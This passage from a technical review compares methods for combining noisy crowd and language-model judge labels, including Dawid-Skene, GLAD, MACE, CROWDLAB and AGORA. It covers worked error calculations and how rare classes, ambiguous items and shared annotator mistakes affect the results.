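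Both models are good at spotting spammers. Paun and colleagues looked at a player who admitted to spamming and had labelled almost everything a new mention. MACE estimated this player's $t_j$ as zero, and in Dawid-Skene the player's answers had almost no effect on the inferred labels. Raw accuracy is a worse guide. New mentions are the most common class, so the seven known spammers had a median accuracy of 55%.

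### Item difficulty

GLAD, which Whitehill, Wu and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, lets accuracy vary between items. Annotator $j$ has an ability $a_j$, item $i$ has an easiness $b_i$ above zero, and

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j b_i}}$$

In GLAD, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5 and 55% at 0.1. As items get harder, every annotator's accuracy approaches 50%. This accounts for some of the mistakes that annotators share, such as missing a faint shadow, but GLAD still treats their errors as independent given the item's difficulty. Models of correlated annotators drop that assumption too.

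Treating the hardest items as a coin toss makes less sense with more than two classes. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that in the multi-class version of the model, annotators still label the hardest items correctly half the time, although random guessing among ten classes would be right only one time in ten. In that version, all wrong answers are also equally likely.

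The Rasch model, from educational testing, subtracts difficulty from ability instead of multiplying. A person with an ability of 2 facing an item with a difficulty of 3 is right only 27% of the time, so the model allows for trick questions that most competent people get wrong. Both models assume each item is equally difficult for everyone, so neither solves Shah's problem, in which half the annotators are good at one type of item and the other half at another. CUBAM, another method in SQUARE, comes closer by giving each item several hidden properties and each annotator a separate weight for each property.

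| Model | Description of an annotator | Free numbers per annotator, four classes | Free numbers per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | Full confusion matrix | 12 | 0 |
| One accuracy | Chance of being right | 1 | 0 |
| Hierarchical | Full matrix, pulled towards the crowd's average | 12, but not independent | 0 |
| MACE | Chance of knowing, and guessing habits | 4 | 0 |
| GLAD | Ability | 1 | 1 |

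The last column shows GLAD's main drawback. Labelling more items gives us more information about the annotators, but each item's difficulty has to be estimated from the few labels that item received. Paun and colleagues found the Phrase Detectives data too sparse to fit models with item difficulty. Wullschleger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted Rasch-type models to six crowd data sets twice, with and without the true labels. The two fits gave very similar estimates of annotators' abilities on five of the six, but their estimates of item difficulty matched less consistently.

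### Models that use item features

None of these models uses the items' content. If two X-rays look almost the same and five radiologists have labelled one of them, their labels say something about the other. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, use this by replacing the class prior with a classifier. For two classes, the log-odds of an item being positive become

$$\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}=w\cdot x_i+\text{the annotators' weighted votes}$$

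where $x_i$ is a list of measured features, such as the size and shape of a lesion, and $w$ holds the classifier's weights. EM runs as before, except that each M-step also refits the classifier to the current posteriors. The classifier and the annotators' error rates therefore improve together.

Raykar and colleagues tested the joint method on 2,115 suspicious regions in mammograms, with biopsy results as the true labels. They simulated five radiologists, two good and three little better than chance. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign region. A classifier trained on the biopsy results reached 0.915. The joint method reached 0.913 without them, and training on majority-vote labels gave 0.882. In another run, the joint method reached 0.905, compared with 0.884 for estimating the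 labels first and then training the classifier.

The simulated radiologists made errors exactly as the model assumes. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the joint method's classifier still scored higher than the one trained on majority-vote labels (0.879 against 0.828). But the joint method's estimated labels were barely better than the majority-vote labels (0.944 against 0.937).

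Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, combine annotators with a classifier that someone has already trained. They take a weighted average of class probabilities, with no EM:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{w_M\,\hat p_{M,i}+\sum_j w_j\,\hat p_{ij}}{w_M+\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $\hat p_{M,i}$ is the classifier's prediction for item $i$, and the sums cover the annotators who labelled it. Each annotator's label becomes a prediction $\hat p_{ij}$ that gives the chosen class probability $P$ and splits the rest evenly among the other classes. $P$ is the same for every annotator and equals the average rate at which annotators match the majority. An annotator's weight depends on how often they agree with the other annotators, and the classifier's weight depends on how often it matches the majority vote. Both weights are measured relative to a baseline that always gives the most common label. The classifier's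 weight is also multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, each image has two labels on average, annotators agree 90% of the time, and the classifier matches the majority on 94% of images. The weights are then 0.89 for each annotator and 1.32 for the classifier. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and "cat" 0.03, and one annotator answers "cat", "dog" wins 0.57 to 0.38. If a second annotator also answers "cat", "cat" wins 0.53 to 0.41.

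Goh and colleagues tested CROWDLAB on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. For a harder test, they built a subset from the least accurate annotators' labels and checked how well each method flagged wrong majority-vote labels. When CROWDLAB used the better of two classifiers, errors were about 21 times as common among the 100 labels it rated least reliable as in the whole subset. The figure was 15 for Dawid-Skene, 16 for GLAD and 22 for the classifier alone, so CROWDLAB's advantage over Dawid-Skene and GLAD probably comes mostly from the classifier. Labels made this way depend partly on a classifier's predictions, which becomes a problem if someone uses them to score that classifier or a similar one.

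### Comparing the methods

SQUARE compared methods on public data sets with answer keys. The table gives the average percentage of correct labels over seven two-class sets, first with the real crowd labels and then with simulated ones. In the simulations, Sheshadri and Lease kept the record of who labelled what but gave the annotators new accuracies around a chosen average.

| Method | Real labels | Simulated, average 55% | 65% | 75% | 95% |
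|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 79.2 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 82.4 | 97.8 |
| ZenCrowd (one accuracy) | 77.2 | 56.6 | 77.8 | 85.2 | 99.8 |
| GLAD | 78.7 | 52.6 | 70.3 | 84.8 | 98.6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 82.2 | 45.0 | 85.3 | 91.2 | 99.9 |
| Raykar's method without features | 80.9 | 56.9 | 86.1 | 95.3 | 99.7 |

Without features, Raykar's method is Dawid-Skene with a prior that annotators are usually right. That prior helped a lot when annotators were close to guessing. On the real labels, Dawid-Skene had the best average, but no method was best on every data set. GLAD did best on photographs of smiling faces, a data set from the paper that introduced GLAD. Sheshadri and Lease caution that the large gaps in the simulations may be an artifact.

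Five years later, Paun and colleagues compared six models on four language data sets. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for majority vote and for the four models they could fit to every data set.

| Task | Items | Majority vote | Pooled | Dawid-Skene | Hierarchical | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 177 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Order of events | 462 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
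| Whether one sentence implies another | 800 | 90 | 89 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Phrase Detectives | 5,892 | 88 | 87 | 94 | 89 | 93 |

Modelling the differences between annotators mattered most. On the sentence task, a model with item difficulty but no annotator differences scored 89%, and one with both scored 93%, no better than the hierarchical model. The hierarchical model did badly on Phrase Detectives, probably because it pulls all annotators towards a single average, which suits neither the few excellent players nor the many poor ones in that crowd.

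The more recent comparison by Wullschleger and colleagues supports combining Rasch-type models with confusion matrices. Rasch-type models came first on four of six data sets, though by small margins, and the versions that added a confusion matrix were the most consistent. Plain Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of lookalike animals, where it matters which species people mix up.

### Small sets and language-model judges

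AGORA, the method that Ahn developed for panels of language-model judges, starts from the fact that ratings have an order. A judge who gives a 4 instead of a 5 has made a smaller mistake than one who gives a 1, but Dawid-Skene treats the five ratings as unrelated classes. AGORA gives each item a hidden quality $u_i$ and each judge a slope $a_j$ and a set of thresholds $c_{jr}$:

$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ rates item } i \text{ at least } r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j u_i-c_{jr})}}$$

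A judge with a steep slope responds strongly to quality and gets more weight. The thresholds account for judges who are lenient or severe. Five judges using a five-point scale have 25 slopes and thresholds in total, while Dawid-Skene's confusion matrices have 125 cells. With 50 summaries, 86% of those cells contain fewer than five observations.

On all 1,600 news summaries, AGORA's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.556, almost the same as Dawid-Skene's. With 50 summaries, AGORA reached 0.550 and Dawid-Skene 0.529. Like Dawid-Skene, MACE and GLAD ignore the order of the ratings, but they scored 0.546 and 0.543, so most of the gap between AGORA and Dawid-Skene seems to come from the number of parameters. An average that dropped each summary's highest and lowest rating scored 0.545.

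Ahn also drew 30 random five-judge panels from a pool of 14 models. With 50 items, the plain average beat Dawid-Skene on all three benchmarks (summaries, dialogue and translation). AGORA beat the average by 0.008 on summaries and 0.003 on dialogue, and tied with it on translation. Its advantage was larger when the judges were more uneven. When Ahn added up to eight judges who rated at random, the average's score on summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed above 0.54. Ahn suggests checking how much the judges differ in their agreement with the rest of the panel, which requires no human ratings.

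### When majority vote does as well

Majority vote is hard to beat when nearly all annotators are good, as on the word-sense task, where they were over 95% accurate. It also does well when each item has many labels, as on CIFAR-10H, where it matches the original labels on 99.2% of images. It can also do as well as other methods when there is too little data to tell good annotators from bad. In SQUARE, no method improved on it for a set of 100 items labelled by 150 people.

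De-Marcos and colleagues have some basis for preferring majority vote among their eleven language models, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite Paun and colleagues among studies in which voting outperformed Dawid-Skene, but in that comparison voting tied with it on two tasks and did worse on the other two.

Even when Dawid-Skene recovers more true labels than majority vote, the benefit to a classifier trained on them can be modest. In the retail simulation described earlier, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* reports a gain of 1.2 to 1.8 points over majority vote in F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a simpler classifier, the difference was under one point.

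### The answer keys behind the comparisons

Ranking aggregation methods by accuracy requires trusted labels, and mistakes in those labels can change which method ranks first. Suppose two methods label 800 items on a two-class task and disagree about 40 of them. If the first is right on 24 and the second on 16 according to the answer key, the first is one percentage point more accurate. But if the key is wrong on five of the 24, the correct count is 19 to 21, and the second is more accurate. The disputed items are probably the hard ones, where the experts who wrote the key were also most likely to make mistakes.

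Many of the published gaps are about this small. On CIFAR-10H, majority vote and the original labels disagree on only 78 of the 10,000 images. Goh and colleagues treat the original labels as true because earlier checks found few errors in them, but even a few errors could account for a large part of those 78 disagreements. Small choices in the set-up also matter. On the sentence task, majority vote scores 90% in Paun and colleagues' comparison and 91.9% in SQUARE, perhaps because the two comparisons broke ties differently. That difference is about as large as Dawid-Skene's lead over majority vote in Paun and colleagues' comparison.

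Because experts disagree too, Paun and colleagues added a test that doesn't need reference labels. They hid a fifth of each annotator's labels at a time and measured how well each model predicted them. Dawid-Skene came last on the word-sense task, although 99% of its consensus labels were right, because it had overfitted its many error rates to a small data set. The hierarchical models did better. But models score well on this test by predicting annotators' answers, including their shared mistakes.

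## Errors from sparse labels, rare classes and ambiguous items

A consensus can be wrong even when annotators err independently, because two or three of them will sometimes make the same mistake by chance. Suppose each annotator is right with probability $p$ on a two-class task. A vote of three fails when two or three are wrong, and a vote of five fails when at least three are wrong:

$$E_3=(1-p)^3+3p(1-p)^2$$

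$$E_5=(1-p)^5+5p(1-p)^4+10p^2(1-p)^3$$

At $p=0.8$, the first sum is 0.008 + 0.096, or 10.4%, and the second comes to 5.8%.

| Accuracy of each annotator | Error with three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 70% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| 60% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Extra votes help little when the annotators are weak. Dawid-Skene also does not help when the classes are equally common and the annotators are equally accurate, because it gives those annotators equal weights.

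### Reliabilities estimated from few labels

Dawid-Skene also has to estimate how accurate the annotators are, and poor estimates add further errors. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and have labelled 20 items each. By luck, one got 19 right and the other two got 14 each, so their estimated accuracies are 95%, 70% and 70%. Their weights are then 2.94, 0.85 and 0.85, and the first annotator outvotes the other two combined. On new items the consensus always matches the first annotator's labels, so its error rate is 20%, compared with 10.4% for majority vote.

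Large errors in estimated annotator accuracy are not unusual when each annotator labels few items. Even with an answer key, an annotator who gets 80 of 100 items right has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. With 8 right out of 10, the interval is about 49% to 94%. Dawid-Skene has no answer key, so its estimates are less certain. *Error Rate Bounds in Crowdsourcing Models* (2013) therefore gives separate error bounds for an "oracle" rule that knows the annotators' reliabilities and for a weighted vote that learns its weights from the data. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes the estimation problem as overfitting and proposes pooled and hybrid models to reduce it.

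### A rare class

If only 2% of items are positive, an annotator who labels 100 items sees about two positives, so their sensitivity is estimated from about two answers. But rare classes cause problems even when the error rates are known exactly.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 items are positive, and three annotators, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, independently label every item. The table shows the expected results.

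| Positive votes | Truly positive items | Truly negative items | Posterior for positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 102 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 77 | 70 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 19 | 1,327 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 2 | 8,402 | 0.0002 |

Majority vote labels 250 items positive, but 71 of those labels (28%) are false. It also misses 21 of the 200 real positives, for a total of 92 wrong labels and an error rate of only 0.9%. Two or more annotators raise a false alarm on the same negative item just 0.7% of the time, but there are 49 negatives for every positive, so these errors make up a large share of the positive labels. Precision and recall depend heavily on the few positives, so labels that are 99% accurate overall can still distort both measures badly.

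With the correct error rates, Dawid-Skene gives the same labels as majority vote, but only just. For an item with two positive votes, the posterior is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.8^2\times0.2}{0.02\times0.8^2\times0.2+0.98\times0.05^2\times0.95}=0.52$$

If the fitted class prior were 1.8% instead of 2%, this posterior would fall to 0.497, and all 147 items with two positive votes would be labeled negative. The consensus would then contain about one false positive but would miss 98 of the 200 real positives. Its overall accuracy would still be 99%. An estimate of 1.8% would not be unusual, since the share of positives in a random sample of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points.

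On real data, the benefit of Dawid-Skene for rare classes seems to depend on the number of labels per item. In *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the rarest class Dawid-Skene and majority vote recovered. On 11 two-class data sets with at least ten labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 83% on average and majority vote 73%. On the two sets with fewer than five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 68% and majority vote 69%. Two data sets are weak evidence, though, and on three sparsely labelled sets with more than two classes, Dawid-Skene recovered 90% and majority vote 83%. Dawid-Skene can also miss most of the rarest class when items have many labels. It recovered 22% on a set of weather-related sentiment labels with 20 labels per item, where majority vote recovered 11%.

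Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues propose a Rasch-type model with separate abilities and difficulties for each class. It recovered 86% of the rare class across all the two-class data sets, compared with 81% for Dawid-Skene. On the four data sets with the most items, its recall was higher than Dawid-Skene's but its F1 was lower (0.79 against 0.83), so it probably finds more true positives partly by accepting more false positives.

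People also tend to miss more positives when positives are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority vote raises a miss rate this high. If each annotator independently detects a positive with probability $p$, a majority vote of three detects it with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$, which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. In the experiment, the miss rate rose as the number of votes per image increased from one to seven.

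Dawid-Skene can in principle do better than majority vote because it can label an item positive without a majority of positive votes. Suppose seven annotators each miss 51.1% of the positives, raise false alarms on 5% of the negatives and err independently. With a class prior of 10%, three positive votes out of seven give a posterior of 0.90. Labeling these items positive would cut the miss rate from 52% under majority vote to 25%. The retail simulation described earlier, from *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, is consistent with this. Dawid-Skene's lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 percentage points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms.

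### Turning probabilities into hard labels

In the rare-class example, 104 of the consensus positives have a posterior of 0.99 and 147 have a posterior of 0.52. Hard labels record both groups as "positive", although nearly half of the second group is wrong and almost none of the first. The posteriors, unlike the hard labels, identify the 147 uncertain items, so an evaluator could send just those to a fourth annotator. That annotator's answer would move each item's posterior to 0.95 or 0.19.

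Evaluators can also use the probabilities directly in scoring, as they did for the volcanoes on Venus. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) rescored hate-speech classifiers this way on 1,200 items, using Dawid-Skene posteriors. If an item has posterior probability $q$ of being positive, a positive answer adds $q$ to the true positives and $1-q$ to the false positives, while a negative answer adds $q$ to the false negatives and $1-q$ to the true negatives.

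Suppose a system labels as positive the same 250 items that the annotators' majority did. Scored against hard labels, it has 250 true positives and a perfect score. Scored against the posteriors, it correctly gets 179 true positives and 71 false positives. But the posteriors don't show which of the 147 doubtful items are positive, so a system that labelled all of them correctly would still lose credit for about half.

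Passonneau and Carpenter also suggest giving uncertain labels less weight in evaluation, though most of their own consensus labels were close to certain. With 20 to 25 labels per sentence, 97% of the consensus labels for the noun "date" had a posterior of at least 0.99, as did 81% of those for the verb "help", on which pairs of trained annotators had agreed only 58% of the time. This confidence comes partly from having so many labels, but some of it may be unjustified because the model doesn't account for differences in difficulty between sentences.

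### Overconfident posteriors

Posterior probabilities are calibrated if they match the share of labels that are correct, so about 80% of labels with a posterior of 0.8 should be correct. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, prove that the exact posterior is calibrated when the model is true. A fitted posterior may not be calibrated, because the model treats estimated error rates as exact, ignores item difficulty, and counts votes as independent evidence even when annotators share mistakes.

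On 39 data sets with human labels, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 13.6 percentage points for Dawid-Skene, which tended to be overconfident. It was 12.0 points for majority vote, which tended to be underconfident when the share of votes was used as the probability. This underconfidence is expected, because four votes out of five give a share of 0.8, but the posterior probability is 0.98 if the annotators are independent and each 80% accurate. Errors in the answer keys probably exaggerate Dawid-Skene's overconfidence. If 3% of a two-class key were wrong at random, labels that were right 99% of the time would match the key only 96% of the time.

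Temperature scaling can reduce the problem. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, with $T$ chosen to fit items whose labels are known. If $T$ is 2, a posterior of 0.99 falls to 0.91 and one of 0.52 to 0.51. The most probable class stays the same, so temperature scaling doesn't correct any labels. It cut Dawid-Skene's average gap from 13.6 points to 5.9.

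A correction that also shifts the probabilities up or down can change the labels. Epping and colleagues tested one in a second experiment with blood cells, where annotators gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and 20% of the cells were cancerous. Even after correction for each annotator's own bias, the average of nine answers was far too low. Roughly 75% of the images with an average between about 0.29 and 0.43 showed cancerous cells. When the averages were also corrected using images with known labels, the miss rate fell from about 55% to 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

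### Items without a single true label

Some items may have no single correct class. Careful people can disagree about whether a post is intolerant or a web page is relevant to a search without either side making a mistake. Dawid-Skene can't represent this because it assumes that every item has one correct class, and so treats every disagreement as somebody's error.

Dawid-Skene can estimate a 20% error rate for annotators who never misread an item. This happens if, for example, everyone agrees on half of the items, while on the other half 60% of people favour one label and 40% the other, with each label equally likely to be the more popular one. With many annotators per item, the consensus settles on the more popular label. Each annotator matches it on 80% of all items, and the model treats the other 20% as errors.

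Dawid-Skene then applies that 80% to every item. If a new item's five labels split three to two, it gives the leading label a posterior of 0.80. But only the ambiguous items produce such splits, and for them the probability that the leading label is the one most annotators would choose is only 0.60.

More labels raise the model's posterior for the leading class even when the item is ambiguous. If annotators are 80% accurate and the two classes are equally common, a class's odds quadruple with each vote it leads by. When 55% of the labels are positive, 20 labels give a lead of two votes and a posterior of 0.94, 40 labels give a lead of four and a posterior of 0.996, and 100 labels give a lead of ten and odds of about a million to one.

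Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov (2019), in *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling*, give the example of 210 workers, all 80% accurate, of whom 110 label an item 1 and 100 label it 0. The usual model is practically certain that the label is 1, although this means that 100 workers were wrong when it would expect about 42. They propose that each item instead has its own distribution of labels. A worker who looks at the item first forms a judgment drawn from that distribution, and then may record it wrongly. If a share $q$ of these judgments is 1 and workers record them correctly with probability $a$, the expected share of 1s among the recorded labels is

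$$s=qa+(1-q)(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{s-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

For the 210 workers, $s$ is 0.524 and $q$ is 0.54. Raw vote shares are a poor substitute because, under the formula, these workers' mistakes would cause 20% of the votes to be 0 even on an item that everyone perceives as a 1.

Fedorova and colleagues tested how well each approach recovers the distributions. They simulated 20 workers labelling 2,000 items and drew each item's $q$ at random between 0 and 1. They then fitted two versions of GLAD, which models item difficulty. One version assumed a single true label per item, and the other assumed a distribution. The mean squared error of the estimated $q$ was 0.071 with a single label and 0.010 with a distribution. Guessing 0.5 for every item would have given 0.083, only slightly worse than the single-label version, whose estimates clustered near 0 and 1. The test favoured the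 distribution version because the simulated data followed that version's assumptions.

They also compared the two approaches on seven real data sets with expert labels. The table shows their results for Dawid-Skene. Log loss penalises a method for giving the expert's label a low probability. Lower is better, and equal probabilities for all classes would score 1.

| Task | Accuracy, one true label | Accuracy, distribution | Log loss, one true label | Log loss, distribution |
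|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or posed smiles | 76.7% | 76.1% | 2.47 | 0.82 |
| Relevance of web search results | 85.7% | 79.7% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Relevance of web pages (TREC) | 51.9% | 49.0% | 1.40 | 1.14 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 92.6% | 92.3% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Order of events | 94.2% | 94.4% | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| Adult content on web pages | 75.7% | 77.5% | 1.35 | 0.51 |
| Price range of household goods | 31.3% | 33.8% | 80.37 | 3.13 |

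Ordinary Dawid-Skene was more accurate on four of the seven tasks, but its probabilities were worse on six. On four tasks, they were worse than giving every class the same probability. In a further test on the smiles, the log loss of the single-label version of GLAD got worse as the number of labels per image grew, while that of the distribution version improved. With only three labels per image, from which a distribution is hard to estimate, the distribution version did worse on both accuracy and log loss.

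### Keeping the distribution or choosing one label

Researchers now often call disagreement between reasonable annotators "human label variation". *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes how attitudes toward it changed. Dawid and Skene treated disagreement as a nuisance, later work found that disagreements about parts of speech followed linguistic patterns, and Plank argued in a 2022 position paper for keeping the variation throughout machine learning.

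Annotators sometimes disagree because the classes are poorly defined. For the verb "meet", Passonneau and Carpenter found that in 19% of cases a trained annotator chose the dictionary sense about meeting a need, while most crowd workers chose the one about satisfying a condition. The dictionary's next edition dropped the sense the crowd preferred. More precise estimates of the annotators' error rates wouldn't have shown who was right.

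The main argument for keeping the label distribution is that a single label makes an ambiguous item look certain. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) gives the example of a photograph that could reasonably show a cat or a dog. A classifier trained on "cat" alone learns a confidence that the picture doesn't justify. The same problem affects evaluation. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) notes that ordinary calibration measures mix up a model's confidence with variation between people. If 60% of people find each of a set of posts hateful, a model that gives every post a probability of 0.6 matches them perfectly but would look badly underconfident when measured against majority labels.

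Some of the apparent benefit of label distributions may come from collecting more labels, which also improves the majority label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects by training image classifiers on old labels, new majority labels and new label distributions. The distributions were most useful for calibration on disputed images, where the classifiers' probabilities came closer to the spread of human answers.

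In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) had annotators answer five questions about 300 TikTok posts. On the two questions where annotators mostly agreed, they scored models against the majority vote. On the other three, they compared the share of "yes" answers over five runs of a model with the share among annotators. The largest model in the Qwen family had the best F1 on both agreed questions. On the disputed question of whether a post was intolerant, the 7-billion-parameter version matched the annotators better than the 72-billion one, with a squared error of 0.12 against 0.20. The 72-billion version did slightly better on the other two disputed questions. This is one small data set, and five runs give only a rough estimate of a model's uncertainty.

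A panel of language models can't easily provide such distributions. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement among model annotators only partly matches disagreement among people.

Training a classifier on a single majority-vote label per item can also be safer than training it on every label, if the user can't model the labelling well and only needs the right class. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares the two methods in a simplified mathematical model with $m$ labels per item. If the assumptions about how people label are right, using every label gives calibrated probabilities, and the variance of the learned decision boundary shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. Majority vote gives miscalibrated probabilities, and the variance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. But if the assumptions are wrong, extra labels may stop improving the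 boundary when every label is used, while majority vote keeps improving at its slower rate.

Many uses end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to remove a post or treat a patient. A probability is still useful for making that decision, because the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any probability above 0.1, but hard labels set with a threshold of 0.5 rule that out.

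Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, needed a single figure for how much private grant money American universities received for research. Three people read a sample of 651 grant descriptions and agreed on whether the purpose was research in 77% of them. An earlier report had given a range of $11 billion to $15 billion, depending on who did the reading, but Koomullil argues that "an office cannot act on" such a range. The three readers therefore discussed the 152 descriptions they had disagreed on and settled on one answer for each, which put the total at $13.49 billion. Using each reader's original labels instead moved the total by as much as $3.93 billion, 2.7 times the width of the sampling-error interval.

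## What happens when annotators share mistakes

Extra labels correct an annotator's mistakes only if the other annotators don't make the same ones. If a faint shadow misleads most radiologists, collecting labels from more of them repeats the error, and Dawid-Skene treats each repetition as further evidence. This happens because the model estimates annotators' error rates entirely from how they agree and disagree.

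### How agreement reveals accuracy

Take two classes, and annotators who are equally accurate on both. Annotators 1 and 2, with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently, the share of items on which they agree is

$$a_{12}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

This becomes simpler on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Write $b_1=2p_1-1$ for annotator 1's accuracy on that scale, and $c_{12}=2a_{12}-1$ for the pair's agreement. Then

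$$c_{12}=b_1b_2$$

Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time both have a $b$ of 0.6, so $c_{12}$ is 0.36 and they agree on 68% of items. But we can't recover their accuracies from the 68% alone, because one pair gives one equation with two unknowns. For example, annotators with accuracies of 95% and 70% would also agree on 68% of items.

A third annotator adds one unknown and two more agreement rates, which makes three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying $c_{12}$ by $c_{13}$ and dividing by $c_{23}$ cancels everything except annotator 1's accuracy:

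$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}=\frac{b_1b_2\cdot b_1b_3}{b_2b_3}=b_1^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b_1=\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

If all three pairs agree on 68% of items, $b_1$ is 0.6 and annotator 1 is right 80% of the time. Nobody had to know a single true label. (The negative square root gives the mirror-image fit described earlier.)

The full two-class model also needs at least three annotators. Its unknowns are the class prior and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity, which makes seven unknowns for three annotators. Three annotators can produce eight patterns of votes, whose shares must sum to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. Two annotators would provide only three numbers for five unknowns, while four would provide 15 for nine.

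Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, solves the seven equations exactly, without EM. The solution needs only eight counters, one per voting pattern. It gives the same two mirror-image candidates, and one of them is guaranteed to be correct if the three classifiers make independent errors.

### Two annotators with the same blind spots

Now suppose that three annotators are each right 80% of the time, but annotators 1 and 2 trained together and tend to misread the same images. They are both wrong on 11.5% of items, when chance alone would make it 4%, and so they agree on 83% of items instead of 68%. Annotator 3 errs independently and agrees with each of them on 68%. The formula gives

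$$b_1=b_2=\sqrt{\frac{0.66\times0.36}{0.36}}=0.81, \qquad b_3=\sqrt{\frac{0.36\times0.36}{0.66}}=0.44$$

Annotators 1 and 2 therefore appear to be right about 91% of the time, and annotator 3 about 72%. The mistakes that annotators 1 and 2 share raise their estimated accuracy and lower that of annotator 3, who does not make them. If the three were classifiers being evaluated, equally accurate classifiers would appear to be 18 percentage points apart.

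These estimates reproduce all three agreement rates exactly. If the two classes are equally common, the estimates also reproduce the share of every voting pattern, so Dawid-Skene would reach the same estimates with enough data and show no sign of a poor fit.

Shared mistakes distort the model's posteriors more than its labels. When annotators 1 and 2 agree and annotator 3 disagrees, the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to the majority answer, which is right only 61% of the time. The model estimates that 5.6% of the consensus labels are wrong, but the actual error rate is 14.9%, compared with 10.4% for three independent annotators.

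The correlation between the two annotators' errors in this example is 0.47, which is high but realistic. In *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) calculated the dependence between pairs of tests from published studies in which the true disease status was known. For two toxoplasmosis tests in pigs, the dependence was 0.33 among infected animals and 0.49 among uninfected ones. For two ways of detecting a parasitic worm in people, it was just under 0.2.

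### Shared mistakes without copying

Differences in item difficulty have a similar but milder effect. Suppose every annotator is right 95% of the time on half the items and 65% of the time on the rest. Each annotator's overall accuracy is 80%, but any two of them agree on 72.5% of items instead of 68%, because their errors cluster on the hard ones. The formula then estimates everyone's accuracy at 83.5%, which inflates all the annotators' scores equally.

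Burrell and Schoenebeck, in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2023), checked whether items in the same class differ in difficulty, using seven two-class crowdsourcing data sets. For each class, they compared workers' accuracy on the easier half of the items with their accuracy on the harder half, then shuffled the items 999 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. In 10 of the 14 classes, the real gap was larger than in any shuffle. In one class of tweets, it was 60 percentage points, compared with a typical 35 after shuffling. But the data on the order of events showed no sign of a difference in difficulty, so the assumption that items in a class are equally hard does sometimes hold.

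Misleading items do more damage than hard ones. Suppose nine in ten annotators mislabel each misleading item, these items make up 10% of the data, and each annotator labels the other items correctly 88% of the time. Each annotator is still right about 80% of the time overall. But adding annotators only reduces the error of majority vote to 10%, because a large enough group gets every misleading item wrong.

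### Medical tests without a gold standard

The best evidence on how much harm shared mistakes do comes from medicine. Medical statisticians use the two-class Dawid-Skene model, which they call a latent class model, to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Tests for the same antibody are likely to miss the same patients, such as those who have produced little of it.

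Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients, half of them infected, and five tests resembling those for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Four were blood tests that tended to miss the same infected patients. The fifth was a bacterial culture whose errors were independent of theirs. All five had a typical sensitivity of 65%. Specificity was 90% for the blood tests and 99% for the culture.

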